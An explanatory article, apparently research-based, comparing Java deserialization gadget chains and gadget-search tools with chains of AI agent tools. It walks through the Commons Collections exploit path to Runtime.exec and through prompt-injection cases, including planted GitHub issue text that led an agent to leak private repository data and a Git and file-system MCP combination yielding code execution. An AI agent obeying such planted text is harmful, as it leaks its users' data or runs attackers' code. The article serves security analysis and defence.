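# Gadget chains and AI agent tools: can audits that trace back from dangerous operations find harmful combinations of harmless tools?

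## What is a gadget chain, and what are an AI agent's tools?

A gadget chain is a sequence of ordinary pieces of code, already present in a program, that an attacker links together to carry out a harmful operation, such as running a command on someone else's computer. Each piece, called a gadget, is harmless by itself. The term comes from exploit engineering, the practice of turning software flaws into working attacks, and researchers now apply it to AI agents too. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file or send an email. Each tool may be acceptable alone, but some sequence of them can leak private data or run hostile code. One way to look for such sequences is to start from the dangerous operations and trace back to the places where an outsider's data can enter.

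### Attacks that bring no code of their own

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) splits an attack on a running program into two tasks. The attacker must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do what the attacker wants. Attackers traditionally did the second by injecting new machine code. Makers of operating systems and processors responded with a rule that a stretch of memory may be writable or executable but never both, so the processor cannot run injected code. Attackers then turned to code the program had already loaded, at first whole functions from the standard C library. Shacham showed that fragments of two or three instructions are enough, provided each ends in a "return" instruction. That instruction makes the processor look up where to go next in a region of memory called the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can link each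 fragment to the following one.

Some of these fragments are instructions no programmer wrote. Instructions for Intel's x86 processors vary in length and have no separators, so a processor that starts reading partway through one instruction can find a different one, much as "address" contains "dress". *Return-Oriented Programming* (Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues), the later and fuller account, builds gadgets from such fragments, including one that loads a value and another that makes a conditional jump. It shows that the C library alone supplies enough of them for any computation, which challenges the assumption that keeping out malicious code also keeps out malicious behaviour. The paper acknowledges that attackers on most machines hardly need that generality, because a short stretch of reused code can lift the memory protection and let injected code run.

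### Deserialization in Java

The same idea applies at a higher level in Java, where programs keep their data in objects. Every object belongs to a class, which defines the object's data fields and its methods, or pieces of code. To store an object or send it over a network, a program serializes it, or flattens it into a string of bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. Java's own facilities for calling methods on a remote machine rely on deserialization. Oracle's *Addressing Deserialization Vulnerabilities*, a guide for Java developers, warns that the incoming byte stream determines which objects are created, what values their fields hold and how they refer to one another, so whoever writes the stream controls all of this.

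Choosing an object's class matters because the class determines the object's methods. *Automated Discovery of Deserialization Gadget Chains* (Haken, 2018) gives an invented example. A web application expects a user record, whose display method returns the user's name. Elsewhere in the application, a programmer has defined a more specialised kind of user, whose display method reads a thumbnail picture from disk. An attacker sends a record of that second kind with another file's location in place of the thumbnail's, and the application reads out that file. The attacker supplies only data, and the method that reads the file is one the application's own programmers wrote for a harmless purpose.

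Attackers don't always need such a convenient variant of the expected class, which most applications lack. They can also use what Haken calls magic methods, which Java runs automatically while it rebuilds an object. Java's standard hash map, for example, needs one. The map is a table that files each value under a key and arranges its contents by a number computed from each key. Because that arrangement can differ between versions of Java, the map is saved as a plain list of pairs, and rebuilding it inserts every pair again. Each insertion recomputes the key's number by running a method that belongs to the key. The attacker chooses what kind of object the key is, so rebuilding a harmless table can run code in an unrelated class, and that code may call other code in turn.

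Java's type system doesn't stop this, because it checks the object too late. The application states what type of object it expects, but Eckenfels and Gregory point out in *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability* that a good deal of code has already run by the time Java compares the finished object with that type. The application may well report an error after the damage is done.

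### The Commons Collections case

The best-known example involves Apache Commons Collections, a free library that adds to Java's built-in collection types. Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff presented the attack at a security conference in California in January 2015. It drew wide attention that November, when Stephen Breen of Foxglove Security described how it applied to several widely used server products, including WebSphere, WebLogic and Jenkins. Sayar, Bartel and colleagues trace one version of the attack method by method in *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities*.

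The chain begins with a method that Java runs automatically when it rebuilds an object. This method, part of a class in Java's standard runtime that handles annotations (labels that programmers attach to their code), reads a table stored in one of the object's fields. The attacker has chosen the contents of that field. A general-purpose Java mechanism for forwarding calls then turns the read into a lookup in a LazyMap, the first Commons Collections class in the chain.

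A LazyMap is a table that creates missing entries on demand. Apache Commons' *Class LazyMap&lt;K,V&gt;* gives the example of a table that produces the current date when a program looks up the entry "NOW". The LazyMap carries a helper object that creates the missing entry, and in the attack this helper is a ChainedTransformer. A ChainedTransformer passes a value through a series of steps, handing the result of each to the next. A recipe in O'Reilly's *Creating a Chain of Transformations* uses one to multiply a number by 100 and then add 1. The attacker's series includes several InvokerTransformers, each of which calls a named method on whatever object it receives. Apache Commons' commented source code for the library illustrates this with a call that gets an object's name. In the attack, the method names and arguments come from the hostile bytes, and the last call is to Runtime.exec, the standard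 Java method for running an operating-system command. Programs also use Runtime.exec legitimately to start other programs.

The case supplies an instance of each term that the analysis of such attacks relies on.

| Term | Meaning | In the Commons Collections case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A point where data that an attacker may control enters the system | The place where the application accepts serialized bytes from outside |
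| Gadget | An existing, legitimate piece of code that an attacker reuses as one step towards a harmful effect | The self-running restore method, the table lookup, the transformers |
| Sink | An operation that does damage if an attacker controls its input | The method that runs an operating-system command |
| Gadget chain | A sequence of gadgets leading from untrusted input to a dangerous operation | The whole path from the bytes to the command |

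These terms are not used the same way everywhere. Haken, and Vincent (2022) in *Finding Java deserialization gadgets with CodeQL*, use "source" for the method that Java runs automatically, which is one step later than the source in the table. Both were writing about programs that search for chains, and such programs can assume that the bytes are hostile. Sayar and colleagues count the method that runs the command as the last of seven gadgets, while others would call it the sink. These differences are harmless if noticed, but they make the length of a chain hard to compare across publications.

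### Whose fault is a gadget?

People disagreed about whether the library or the applications using it were at fault. The public warning, the CERT Coordination Center's *Apache Commons Collections Java library insecurely deserializes data* (2015), blames the library in its title. But it also quotes from a statement in which Eckenfels and Gregory, writing for the project that maintains the library, held that its classes could not be blamed. The current Apache Commons security policy still places the vulnerability in the application that deserializes untrusted input, not in a library class that happens to be useful for exploiting it. The policy adds that whether a call is dangerous depends on the application around it. Sayar and colleagues agree, and liken gadgets to the "innocent flesh on the bone" of Shacham's title.

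The maintainers' view fits the mechanics better, because InvokerTransformer did nothing during the attack that it does not normally do. But that did not make affected servers any safer, and the project changed the library anyway. Versions 3.2.2 and 4.1 disable the rebuilding of InvokerTransformers from bytes. Sayar and colleagues note that the repair in 3.2.2 altered only one gadget and left three others available for future chains. Eckenfels and Gregory had already compared fixing the known cases to a game of Whack-a-Mole, and had told users that a hardened Commons Collections would not make their applications safe, because other gadgets exist elsewhere.

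### Libraries that nobody calls

An application can be open to this attack even if its code never uses Commons Collections. When a stream of bytes names a class, Java looks for it on the classpath, the list of places from which the running program can load code. If the class is there, Java builds the object. The CERT Coordination Center notes that this happens whether or not the program uses the class. Haken calls this the most important point about gadget chains. Modern applications include libraries that depend on further libraries, and a library included this way can supply gadgets even if the application's own code never uses it.

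The same few lines of deserializing code may thus be nearly harmless in one installation and let an attacker take over the machine in another, depending entirely on what else is on the classpath. Haken concludes that if a vulnerable application has a small classpath with no chain on it, redesigning how it communicates with its clients may not be worth the considerable effort. That is reasonable at the time of the assessment, but less so once somebody adds or updates a library.

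Sayar and colleagues studied how easily a change to a library can make an attack possible. They tested 19 published attacks that run commands on the victim's machine against the available versions of the 14 libraries those attacks use, on 147 versions of the Java runtime, for a total of 256,515 runs. Then they compared the first version of each library that made an attack possible with the version just before it. The developers had added a class in eight cases, marked an existing class as serializable in three, added methods in two, and changed a class from private to public in one. A reviewer reading any one of these changes alone would have had no cause for alarm. Five of the 19 attacks need more than one library, so the maintainers of a single library could not have found the complete chain in their own code.

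When developers did remove gadgets, they took almost six years on average to do so, and 37.5% of the libraries in the study had no patch. The consequences can be serious. Sayar and colleagues report that in 2016 an attacker used a Java deserialization flaw to take control of 2,000 computers at San Francisco's transport agency.

### How an agent uses its tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that acts on some of that text. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes. This list, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all go into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next output. The model then outputs either a plain-text answer or a request to use a tool, with the arguments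 filled in. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

Engineers call this cycle the agent loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the term for OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a version for developers in which the cycle repeats until the model gives a response that contains no tool call. A question about which files are in a folder might take two or three rounds, while a request to rework a program's login code and update the tests can take dozens of tool calls. Anthropic's version also lets developers change or block a tool call before it runs.

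Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when a colleague's flight lands and tell the team. The model generates a call to search the inbox, and the program returns the airline's confirmation. The model then generates a call to look up the flight's status, using the flight number from the confirmation. Once the program returns the arrival time, the model generates a call to send it to the team. This is a tool chain, a sequence of tool calls in which earlier calls supply data or conditions for later ones. The three tools may each have a different author, and no programmer set the sequence in advance. The model determined each call from the request and the results returned so far.

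GitHub's *The agent loop* describes a coding agent whose model receives the full conversation history on every call, including all earlier tool calls and their results. A sentence in the second result can therefore still affect the agent's twentieth action.

### The Model Context Protocol

The developers of early agents wrote most of the tools themselves, and connecting a new service meant writing new code for each AI application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, removes most of that work. A program called an MCP server provides tools, such as access to a calendar or a company's database. An AI application connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required argument format, which the application places in the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the application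 passes the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

A model calls a tool from an MCP server the same way it calls any other tool, but with MCP the user can assemble the collection. A user can connect one agent to several servers written by people who don't know of one another, and add more later. A server can also change its list of tools while the agent is connected to it. The complete set of tools exists only in that user's installation, somewhat as a Java classpath exists only in a particular deployment, and the user may never have looked at it as a whole.

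### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text in its context. Developers mark where each part comes from and train models to give more weight to the user's words than to the contents of a web page, but nothing in the model enforces this distinction the way a processor enforces the rule against executing writable memory. The model can therefore end up following text that was meant only as material.

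Prompt injection deliberately exploits this weakness. In the direct form, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model is likely to read while doing a task for someone else, such as a web page, a shared document or an incoming email. For example, an agent summarizing a user's email may have an attacker's instructions in its context alongside the user's, without the user seeing them. Kai Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in 2023 and demonstrated it on applications built around language models.

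An agent without tools can do limited harm in that position, chiefly by giving its user a misleading answer. But if the agent that summarizes the mail can also open the user's files and send messages, a planted instruction may lead it to fetch a confidential document and send it to an outside address. In that case, the mail tool returns a message correctly, the file tool opens a file the user is entitled to open, and the sending tool delivers what it received to the address in its arguments.

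## How do analysts find gadget chains in software, and how many do they miss?

Analysts search for gadget chains with programs that read an application's compiled code and look for paths from deserialization to a dangerous operation. Hardly anyone could do this by eye. In *Efficient Detection of Java Deserialization Gadget Chains via Bottom-up Gadget Search*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted 88,500 classes and 936,400 methods in Apache Dubbo, a framework that lets servers call one another. Dubbo's developers told them it was almost impossible for the project to recognise every possible chain. Java is still fairly well suited to this kind of search, because the code stays the same during the analysis and an analyst can run a suspected chain to find out whether it works.

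### From compiled code to a list of candidates

Gadget Inspector, which Haken wrote at Netflix and released in 2018, follows the steps in a simple form. The program first lists every class and method on the classpath and records which methods override which. A method overrides another when a specialised class replaces an inherited method with its own version, as with the display method of Haken's two kinds of user record.

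Gadget Inspector then works out how data moves through each method. It does this with taint analysis, which tracks whether data from a source can influence a sink. For example, if a method takes two values and returns the second, an attacker who controls the second value also controls the result. Gadget Inspector records such facts for every method and uses them to build a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. Its graph also shows, for each call, which of the values passed an attacker could control.

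Gadget Inspector looks for chains that run from a source to a sink. The sources are methods that deserialization triggers, such as the one that computes the hash code of a hash map's key. Haken had to enter some of these by hand, because they depend on behaviour inside the Java runtime that isn't visible in the compiled code. The sinks are dangerous methods, such as those that start processes or load classes, and they also come from a hand-written list. If a dangerous method is missing from that list, the tool can't report any chain that ends there.

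Such omissions are common. In *GadgetHunter*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 165 Java deserialization vulnerabilities with public patches and compiled a list of 20 sources and 40 sinks. The earlier lists they compared it with lacked nine of the sources and 15 of the sinks.

Finally, Gadget Inspector searches the graph for paths from sources to sinks and prints each one as a series of method calls. These paths are only candidates, because the analysis makes simplifying assumptions. It assumes that an attacker who controls an object controls everything stored in it, which is usually true of an object built from the attacker's bytes. It also assumes that every condition in the code can be met, so it will report a path even if the dangerous call happens only when a value is both empty and non-empty. To check a candidate, someone has to build the necessary objects and try them, which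 takes around two hours per chain, according to *Sleeping Giants* (Kreyssig, Houy and colleagues, 2025).

### Forward search, backward search and the number of paths

Analysts can start the search from either end of a chain. The table describes a small invented program in which S is a source, X is a sink and the other letters are ordinary methods.

| Method | Methods it can call |
|---|---|
| S (source) | A, B, C |
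| A | D, E |
| B | E, F |
| C | F, G |
| E | X (sink) |
| D, F, G | None |

A forward search starts at S and follows every call it finds, ten in all, five of which don't lead to a dangerous operation. A backward search starts at X and looks for its callers. Only E calls X, only A and B call E, and S calls both A and B, so the search ends after five calls without examining C, D, F or G.

Both searches find the same two chains, S–A–E–X and S–B–E–X. The direction affects only the amount of work, and backward search doesn't always take less. If fifty other methods called E and no source could reach any of them, a backward search would still have to follow all fifty.

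The difficulty grows quickly with the length of the chain. If every step offers ten possible next methods, there are 100,000 five-step paths through only fifty methods. A search can avoid most of this work by visiting each method once, but it then misses some chains. In the example, a forward search that has reached E through A would ignore E when it arrived again through B, and would report only one chain. If the route through A turns out to be impossible, the search has missed the real chain through B. Gadget Inspector takes this shortcut, as Kreyssig and Bartel (2025) point out in *Gleipner*.

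Chen and colleagues count the possible paths for a chain they found in sofa-rpc, a library for communication between servers. At four points in the chain, the next method depends on what kind of object the attacker supplied. Two of these are calls to "equals", which checks whether two objects are the same, and each has 2,751 candidate versions. The other two calls have 148 and 12 candidates. Multiplying the four numbers gives 13,440,769,776 paths.

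Their tool, JDD, first cuts the code into fragments. Each fragment is a run of calls with fixed targets, ending at a sink or at a call whose target depends on the object supplied. JDD analyses each fragment once and notes which values an attacker would have to control for it to work. It then joins fragments, starting with those that contain a sink and working back to the sources. For the sofa-rpc chain, JDD analyses 2,911 fragments and checks at most 1,770,495 possible joins, about 0.01% of the number of paths.

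The reduction in work holds in general. Let *e* be the number of entry points, *n* the number of a chain's calls whose target depends on the object, and *M* the average number of candidate targets for each of those calls. The work in a full forward search grows as *e* × *M*ⁿ, so each extra call of this kind multiplies it by *M*. Chen and colleagues prove that the work in JDD's search grows as *M*²*n*³ + *enM*, which rises far more slowly as chains get longer.

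They also replaced JDD's method with an ordinary forward search and ran both versions on the same libraries. JDD finished in just under eight minutes and found 116 working chains. The forward version took about 17 hours, found 15, and ran out of time on 900 of its starting points. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to reuse, because a forward search analyses the same low-level code again each time it arrives by a new route. Working backward from sinks helps here mainly by letting many chains share the same analysed fragments.

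### Calls that the graph gets wrong

Even a fast search needs an accurate graph, which is hard to build for Java. An analysis can usually narrow down which version of a method a call will run by finding where the program creates the object. But in deserialization the attacker chooses the object, so the call could run any serializable class's version of the method, and a cautious tool adds all of them to the graph.

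Many of those additions are useless to an attacker. One step in the Commons Collections chain passes a value to a transformer, and the library contains dozens of kinds, including one that returns whatever it receives. Li and colleagues note that a tool that looks only at types will list the path through this transformer alongside the path that runs a command, because it can't tell them apart.

Other Java features hide calls altogether. Reflection lets a program call a method whose name it receives as data, as InvokerTransformer does. The code shows the call to the reflection mechanism but not the method that runs. A dynamic proxy is an object that passes every call to a single handler, so the method that runs is not the one the code appears to call. Tools often treat every reflective call as a sink, whatever method it runs, and assume that an attacker can reach every proxy handler. Both shortcuts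 reduce missed chains but add false alarms.

Kreyssig and Bartel describe a known gadget chain in Groovy, a programming language that runs on Java, in which one step looks up a method by name in a registry. Groovy fills that registry at start-up from a separate data file, so to follow the chain properly, a tool would have to read the file and know how Groovy interprets it. None of the seven tools they tested found their simplified copy of the chain.

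General-purpose software for building call graphs has a more basic gap. *Seneca* (2024), a paper on call graphs for deserialization, reports that the leading techniques miss the methods that Java runs automatically while it restores an object. Gadget chains begin with these methods, so an analyst who uses such a graph unmodified may have no starting point.

Outside Java deserialization, some links in gadget chains involve no call between methods. *ChainAgent* (2026), a study of PHP web applications, found that 12.7% of the published exploit chains it examined reuse an intended program function as a gadget. In one case, a flaw lets an attacker write to the database of FreePBX, a telephone system. FreePBX's task scheduler later acts on what the attacker wrote, which lets the attacker run code. Because a stored record connects the two steps, a map of which functions call which would not show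 the connection.

### What each new tool changed

These tools can be compared on precision, the share of reported findings that prove real, and recall, the share of real cases that are reported. Most studies measure recall against ysoserial, a public collection of known Java chains, and usually test 34 of them.

Haken ran Gadget Inspector on the 100 most popular Java libraries. It rediscovered the Commons Collections chain and found new ones in the libraries of two programming languages, Clojure and Scala. It was also used on an internal Netflix application that deserialized untrusted data but put unusually strict limits on which objects it accepted. Security testers had spent several days on the application without producing a working attack, and Netflix had begun to suspect that the limits were enough to prevent one. Within minutes, Gadget Inspector found a chain that crossed seven libraries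 and could copy any file to any location. Netflix then treated the flaw as critical.

Haken thought that Gadget Inspector's simplifications caused few false alarms, but later tests found many. Chen and colleagues found that it reported 126 chains in the libraries in ysoserial, of which three were real. All three were already known, so it had missed 31 of the 34 known chains.

JDD, published in 2024, searches backward for candidate chains and then tests them. It uses the flow of data through each candidate to work out how the attacker's objects must be nested and what conditions their contents must meet. It then generates objects, runs them and adjusts them until execution reaches the sink or time runs out, a form of automated trial and error called fuzzing. On the ysoserial libraries, JDD recovered 27 of the 34 known chains and found 91 new ones, two of them variants of known chains. Fewer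 than one in ten of its 1,362 candidates passed the test. When Chen and colleagues removed the information about how the objects were nested, the number of confirmed chains fell from 116 to 31.

Three of the seven chains that JDD missed contain many fields that can hold almost any kind of object, and the fuzzer ran out of time trying to fill them. Finding the other four requires information that JDD didn't have, such as which methods are dangerous in Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java. JDD also found 127 new chains in current versions of six popular applications, and the developers confirmed them. But in two of those applications, testing reached its six-hour limit with about half the candidates untried, so the true number may be higher.

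Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) present a tool called FLASH in *Precise and Effective Gadget Chain Mining through Deserialization Guided Call Graph Construction*. To build the call graph, FLASH first determines which variables deserialization can restore, and therefore which ones an attacker can set. Where the attacker can choose the object, FLASH includes every possible target of a call. Elsewhere it uses a more exact method, following the objects the program itself creates. It also adds some of the calls that reflection hides. Zhang and colleagues tested FLASH on 30 applications and found 90 new chains, with a 30.8% lower miss rate and a 25.9% lower false-alarm rate than earlier tools.

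FLASH searches for paths using the algorithm of an earlier tool, Tabby. The *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) that accompanies FLASH tells users to set a maximum chain length and to check the results by hand. For those checks, Zhang and colleagues replace the harmful command with a harmless one, such as opening a calculator.

### Asking a language model about the ambiguous calls

GadgetHunter builds on FLASH and uses a language model where the call graph is least reliable. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 85.3% of the gadgets in a candidate chain involve features that ordinary code analysis can't resolve. GadgetHunter therefore divides each candidate into regions where the call targets are certain. At each boundary between regions, it gives the model the calling method's code and asks whether the next call could ever happen. It discards the chain if the model rules out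 any of these calls, and keeps it if the model's answer is inconclusive.

The model then reads each method again and lists the conditions the chain depends on, such as a field that must hold a certain type of object or a value that must not be empty. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks the complete list. GadgetHunter reports a chain only if the solver finds a solution.

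Li and colleagues tested several combinations of these parts, and the results show why they didn't use the model for the whole job. Code analysis alone produced 2,662 candidates, of which 237 were real. When the model judged whole candidates directly, it missed only 11.8% of the known chains, but 88.4% of the chains it accepted were false. It tended to accept any chain that looked plausible. When the model listed the conditions and also judged whether they could hold, false alarms fell to 16.7%, but it missed 44.1% of the known chains and found only six new ones. The complete system found 197 new chains, and 39% of its reports were false.

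Each candidate took about 23.5 seconds and cost about four cents. The model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025 and has since surpassed, so a current model might do better.

Li and colleagues also compared GadgetHunter with earlier tools on the ysoserial libraries. For JDD they used raw results supplied by its developers.

| Tool | Chains reported | Real chains among them | False alarms | Known chains missed, of 34 |
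|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget Inspector | 116 | 3 | 97.4% | 31 |
| FLASH | 12,568 | 101 | 99.2% | 13 |
| JDD, after testing | 157 | 157 | 0% | 11 |
| GadgetHunter | 362 | 221 | 39.0% | 10 |

These figures come from the builders of one of the competing tools, and they don't always match what others published. JDD misses 11 known chains here but seven in Chen and colleagues' paper. FLASH looks far worse here than Zhang and colleagues' description suggests. Li and colleagues attribute this to FLASH's failure to remove impossible paths, but their own adaptation of its analysis produced only 2,662 candidates on the same benchmark, so the choice of settings probably matters a great deal. GadgetHunter's miss rate also differs by one chain within the paper, from 29.4% in the main comparison to 26.5% in the test of its parts.

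In the table, JDD avoids false alarms because it reports only chains it has run, but it misses chains for which it can't build a working object. GadgetHunter finds slightly more of the known chains and many more new ones, but an analyst has to sort through two false reports for every three real ones.

### A test with known answers

Nobody knows how many chains the libraries in Ysoserial contain, so researchers can use it to count only the known chains that a tool misses. Kreyssig and Bartel add that tool builders may end up tuning their tools to such a small collection, and that some tested on only a few of its libraries. Two of the tools they reviewed had been evaluated only on Commons Collections.

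To get around this, Kreyssig and Bartel built Gleipner, a set of small artificial programs containing 120 real chains and 47 decoys, which resemble chains but can't work. Each of its 17 categories tests a different difficulty, such as long chains, large families of overriding methods or calls hidden by reflection. One category contains simplified copies of chains from ysoserial. They knew of 12 search tools and tested the seven they could obtain in a usable form.

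A tool passed a category if it reported every real chain and no decoys. Tabby did best, passing four of the 17 categories. Five of the other tools passed two each, and JDD passed one. Tabby reported 101 of the 120 real chains, but also 35 of the 47 decoys. Crystallizer, which runs its candidates to test them, reported one decoy but only 41 real chains. Kreyssig and Bartel warn against reading much into these totals, because some categories contain many more chains than others. But as with GadgetHunter and JDD, the more selective tool found fewer of the real chains.

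Newer tools were sometimes worse than older ones. Gadget Inspector found all 20 of the chains that test length and all 20 that test families of overriding methods, while JDD found five of the first group and none of the second. JDD ran without its fuzzer, which its developers had not released, but that can't explain the missed chains because a fuzzer only removes candidates. JDD missed chains partly because it had a fixed limit on search depth. Its developers removed the limit after seeing the results, and the new version found all 20 of the chains that test length. JDD did better on ten chains that reach the same sink by different routes. It found all ten, while Gadget Inspector found one, as expected because its search doesn't use a gadget twice.

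GadgetHunter also misses some chains. When Li and colleagues ran it on these three categories, it found 14 of the 20 long chains, 13 of the 20 with overriding methods and one of the ten with different routes. More search time raised the first two figures to 16 and 15. It found only one of the last ten because it summarises what each method does, and so merges ten nearly identical routes into one. Li and colleagues argue that such routes usually amount to the same vulnerability. That is reasonable for deciding whether a library is dangerous, but less so for a developer who needs to close every route.

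One miss may have come from leaving a required library out of the analysis. The known chain through C3P0, a library that manages database connections, also needs a second library. Kreyssig and Bartel found that JDD missed the chain when run on C3P0 alone but found it when they added the second library. They suspect that Chen and colleagues had also left out the second library, although Chen and colleagues attribute their miss to the difficulty of producing valid test data for that chain.

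### Chains that one small change would complete

All these tests concern code that does not change. Sayar and colleagues had shown that minor library updates made several known attacks possible. Kreyssig, Houy and colleagues set out to measure how many other libraries are close to making an attack possible. They call a gadget chain dormant if it lacks only a small piece.

Researchers automatically applied three kinds of small code change to copies of 533 widely used libraries, each with at least one serializable class. They chose changes that a reviewer might accept as harmless. Then they ran three search tools, Tabby, Crystallizer and AndroChain, on the originals and the copies. At least one tool reported additional chains in the modified copies of 139 libraries, or 26.08%.

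Because these tools raise many false alarms, three researchers spent about a working week checking the results by hand. They excluded the less serious sinks, which left 1,990 candidate chains in 126 libraries. They confirmed a real chain in 53 of those libraries, about a tenth of the original 533. There could be more chains, because the researchers moved on to the next library as soon as they confirmed one. In 26 of the 53 libraries, a single kind of change was enough.

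This doesn't mean that one library in ten is likely to acquire a chain in its next update, because the researchers made their changes wherever a library allowed them, often in hundreds of classes at once, which no ordinary update would do. But they examined each library separately, so they would have missed chains that need more than one library, as 15 of the 34 in ysoserial do. They found that the number of serializable classes has tended to rise over time in about half of the 352 libraries with recent releases. An update to any library is therefore a reason to run the audit again.

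### How reliable are the audits when the code doesn't change?

Even for a fixed set of versions, the answer depends on what the audit reports. No finding in this field is more certain than a chain that somebody has run. Candidates that come straight from code analysis are usually false, at least with the tools in Li and colleagues' comparison, so an analyst needs to check them.

A report of no chains is harder to interpret. JDD and GadgetHunter each missed about three in ten of the known chains in that comparison, even though those chains have been public for years (the last addition to ysoserial dates from February 2021). Recall may well be lower on unpublished chains, and the detailed results give some reason to think so. In Vaadin, a framework for building web applications, JDD confirmed 39 chains and GadgetHunter found ten. In Jython, GadgetHunter found 19 and JDD none. Each tool missed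 many real chains that the other found in the same code while looking for the same kind of sink. Running several tools would therefore find more chains than running the best one alone, but no combination has yet given analysts grounds to declare a large Java application free of gadget chains.

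## How far does the comparison between gadgets and agent tools hold?

An attack on an agent uses its tools much as an attack on a Java application uses gadgets. In both, the attacker supplies only data, and code installed for a good reason does the damage.

| | Java deserialization | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Serialized bytes | Text in a web page, message or file |
| What lets the input act | Methods that Java runs automatically while it restores an object | The model's reading of its context |
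| Available steps | Classes on the classpath | Tools connected to the agent |
| What leads from one step to the next | A method call | The model's next tool call |
| Sink | A dangerous method, such as one that runs a command | A tool with outside effects, such as one that sends a message |
| Who puts the collection together | The people who build and deploy the application | Often the user |

The comparison in the second row is the least exact. Java always runs its automatic methods, whereas a model might ignore a planted instruction in its context.

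### Who calls tools "gadgets"?

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, use "gadget" for a tool that could take part in a data leak. They define three roles. An ingestion tool fetches text that an outsider may have written, a privacy access tool reads private data, and a network access tool sends text out. They point out that an attacker who gets instructions to a model through a single tool is normally limited to what that tool can do. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can't read private files, whatever a page contains. But when other tools are connected, instructions in the page may lead the model to use them too.

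In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* (May 2026), Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, calls such attacks "return-to-tool" and likens them to return-oriented programming. In Park's analogy, the approved tools are the gadgets and the attacker's prompt is the chain. Shah and Kathrotia draw the same parallel in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) and also call the tools gadgets.

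Java gadgets are arguably the closer match to agent tools. Like Java methods, tools are whole functions with a purpose, not fragments of machine code, and which ones are available depends on what somebody installed. But in both Java and machine-code attacks, the attacker sets the order of the steps in advance, while an attacker who plants text for an agent can only ask it to take the steps in a certain order.

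The comparison explains why familiar defences detect so little. Park observes that much of the security industry looks for new programs, new files or unusual system activity, and that an agent under attack may produce none of these. It uses its own account and approved tools, so the log shows routine operations. Haken had separated what makes a Java application vulnerable from what makes the vulnerability exploitable, and Park divides the problem in a similar way. Indirect prompt injection gets the attacker's text to the model, and the connected tools determine how much harm can follow.

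### The GitHub data leak

In the clearest public example, every tool worked as designed. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, concerns the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The company's researchers set up an account with a public repository (a store of code) and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, or problem report, on a public repository, so they filed one that contained planted instructions. They then asked an agent using Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, to look at the open issues, as the account's owner might.

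The tool that reads issues brought the planted text into the model's context, so it was the source. The agent then used the server's tools to read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. Opening the pull request was the sink, because anyone can read pull requests there. This one disclosed the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

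Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching them.

As with Commons Collections, the question of fault came up. Invariant Labs called the problem a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but also wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. In August 2025, GitHub added a check for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. That may stop a stolen password from leaking, but such a check isn't designed to detect private information like a salary or a plan to move.

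*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists the GitHub case as an attack confirmed in production. In its own account, Invariant Labs describes a demonstration on repositories made for the purpose and reports no real theft.

This leak also differs from the Commons Collections chain, where the attacker's data ran all the way to the command. Here the attacker's text determined which tools the model called, while the private data travelled separately from the reading tool to the pull request. Leaks therefore take more work to find than chains that run a command, because an audit has to establish both that untrusted text can enter the context and that private data can reach a tool that sends it out. They are also harder to build in one respect, because the attacker needs access to private data as well as a way to insert text and a way to send the data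 out.

### Anthropic's Git and file-system servers

In a second case, the attack needed tools from two MCP servers, both published by Anthropic. One works with Git, a program that records successive versions of code, and the other reads and writes files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes how an attacker could combine the two to run code on the user's machine. The security company Aviatrix dates the public disclosure to January 2026.

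Any tool that reads outside text could be the source. One tool on the Git server could turn an ordinary folder into a Git repository, and the file-system server could then write files there, including the repository's settings. Some of those settings specify commands that Git runs during its normal work. When the agent later used an ordinary Git tool in that folder, Git ran the attacker's command.

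Neither server needed a tool for running commands. An auditor who listed the dangerous tools by name would probably have left out the one that triggered the command, just as Gadget Inspector can't report a chain to a method missing from its list of sinks. Cyata notes that many AI-based code editors could write files themselves, without the file-system server, so an audit limited to MCP servers could have missed half of the combination.

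Unlike the GitHub leak, this case involved flaws in one of the components, the Git server. A user sets it up for a particular repository, but it didn't check that requests stayed within that repository, and its tool for creating repositories accepted any folder. These flaws let an attacker delete files or read them into the model's context even without the second server. To run code, the attacker also needed a way to write files.

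The combination seems to have affected how seriously people took the flaw. Cyata reported the missing check in June 2025, but the report was not accepted at first. In July it sent a second report that included code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it in September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), which reproduces the official record, shows that the developers removed the repository-creating tool because the server was meant only for existing repositories. It lists version 2025.9.25 as the first safe one for that flaw, but Cyata, which found three flaws in all, recommends 2025.12.18 or later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, Cyata also advised users to review which servers they run together.

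### When the attacker supplies the tool

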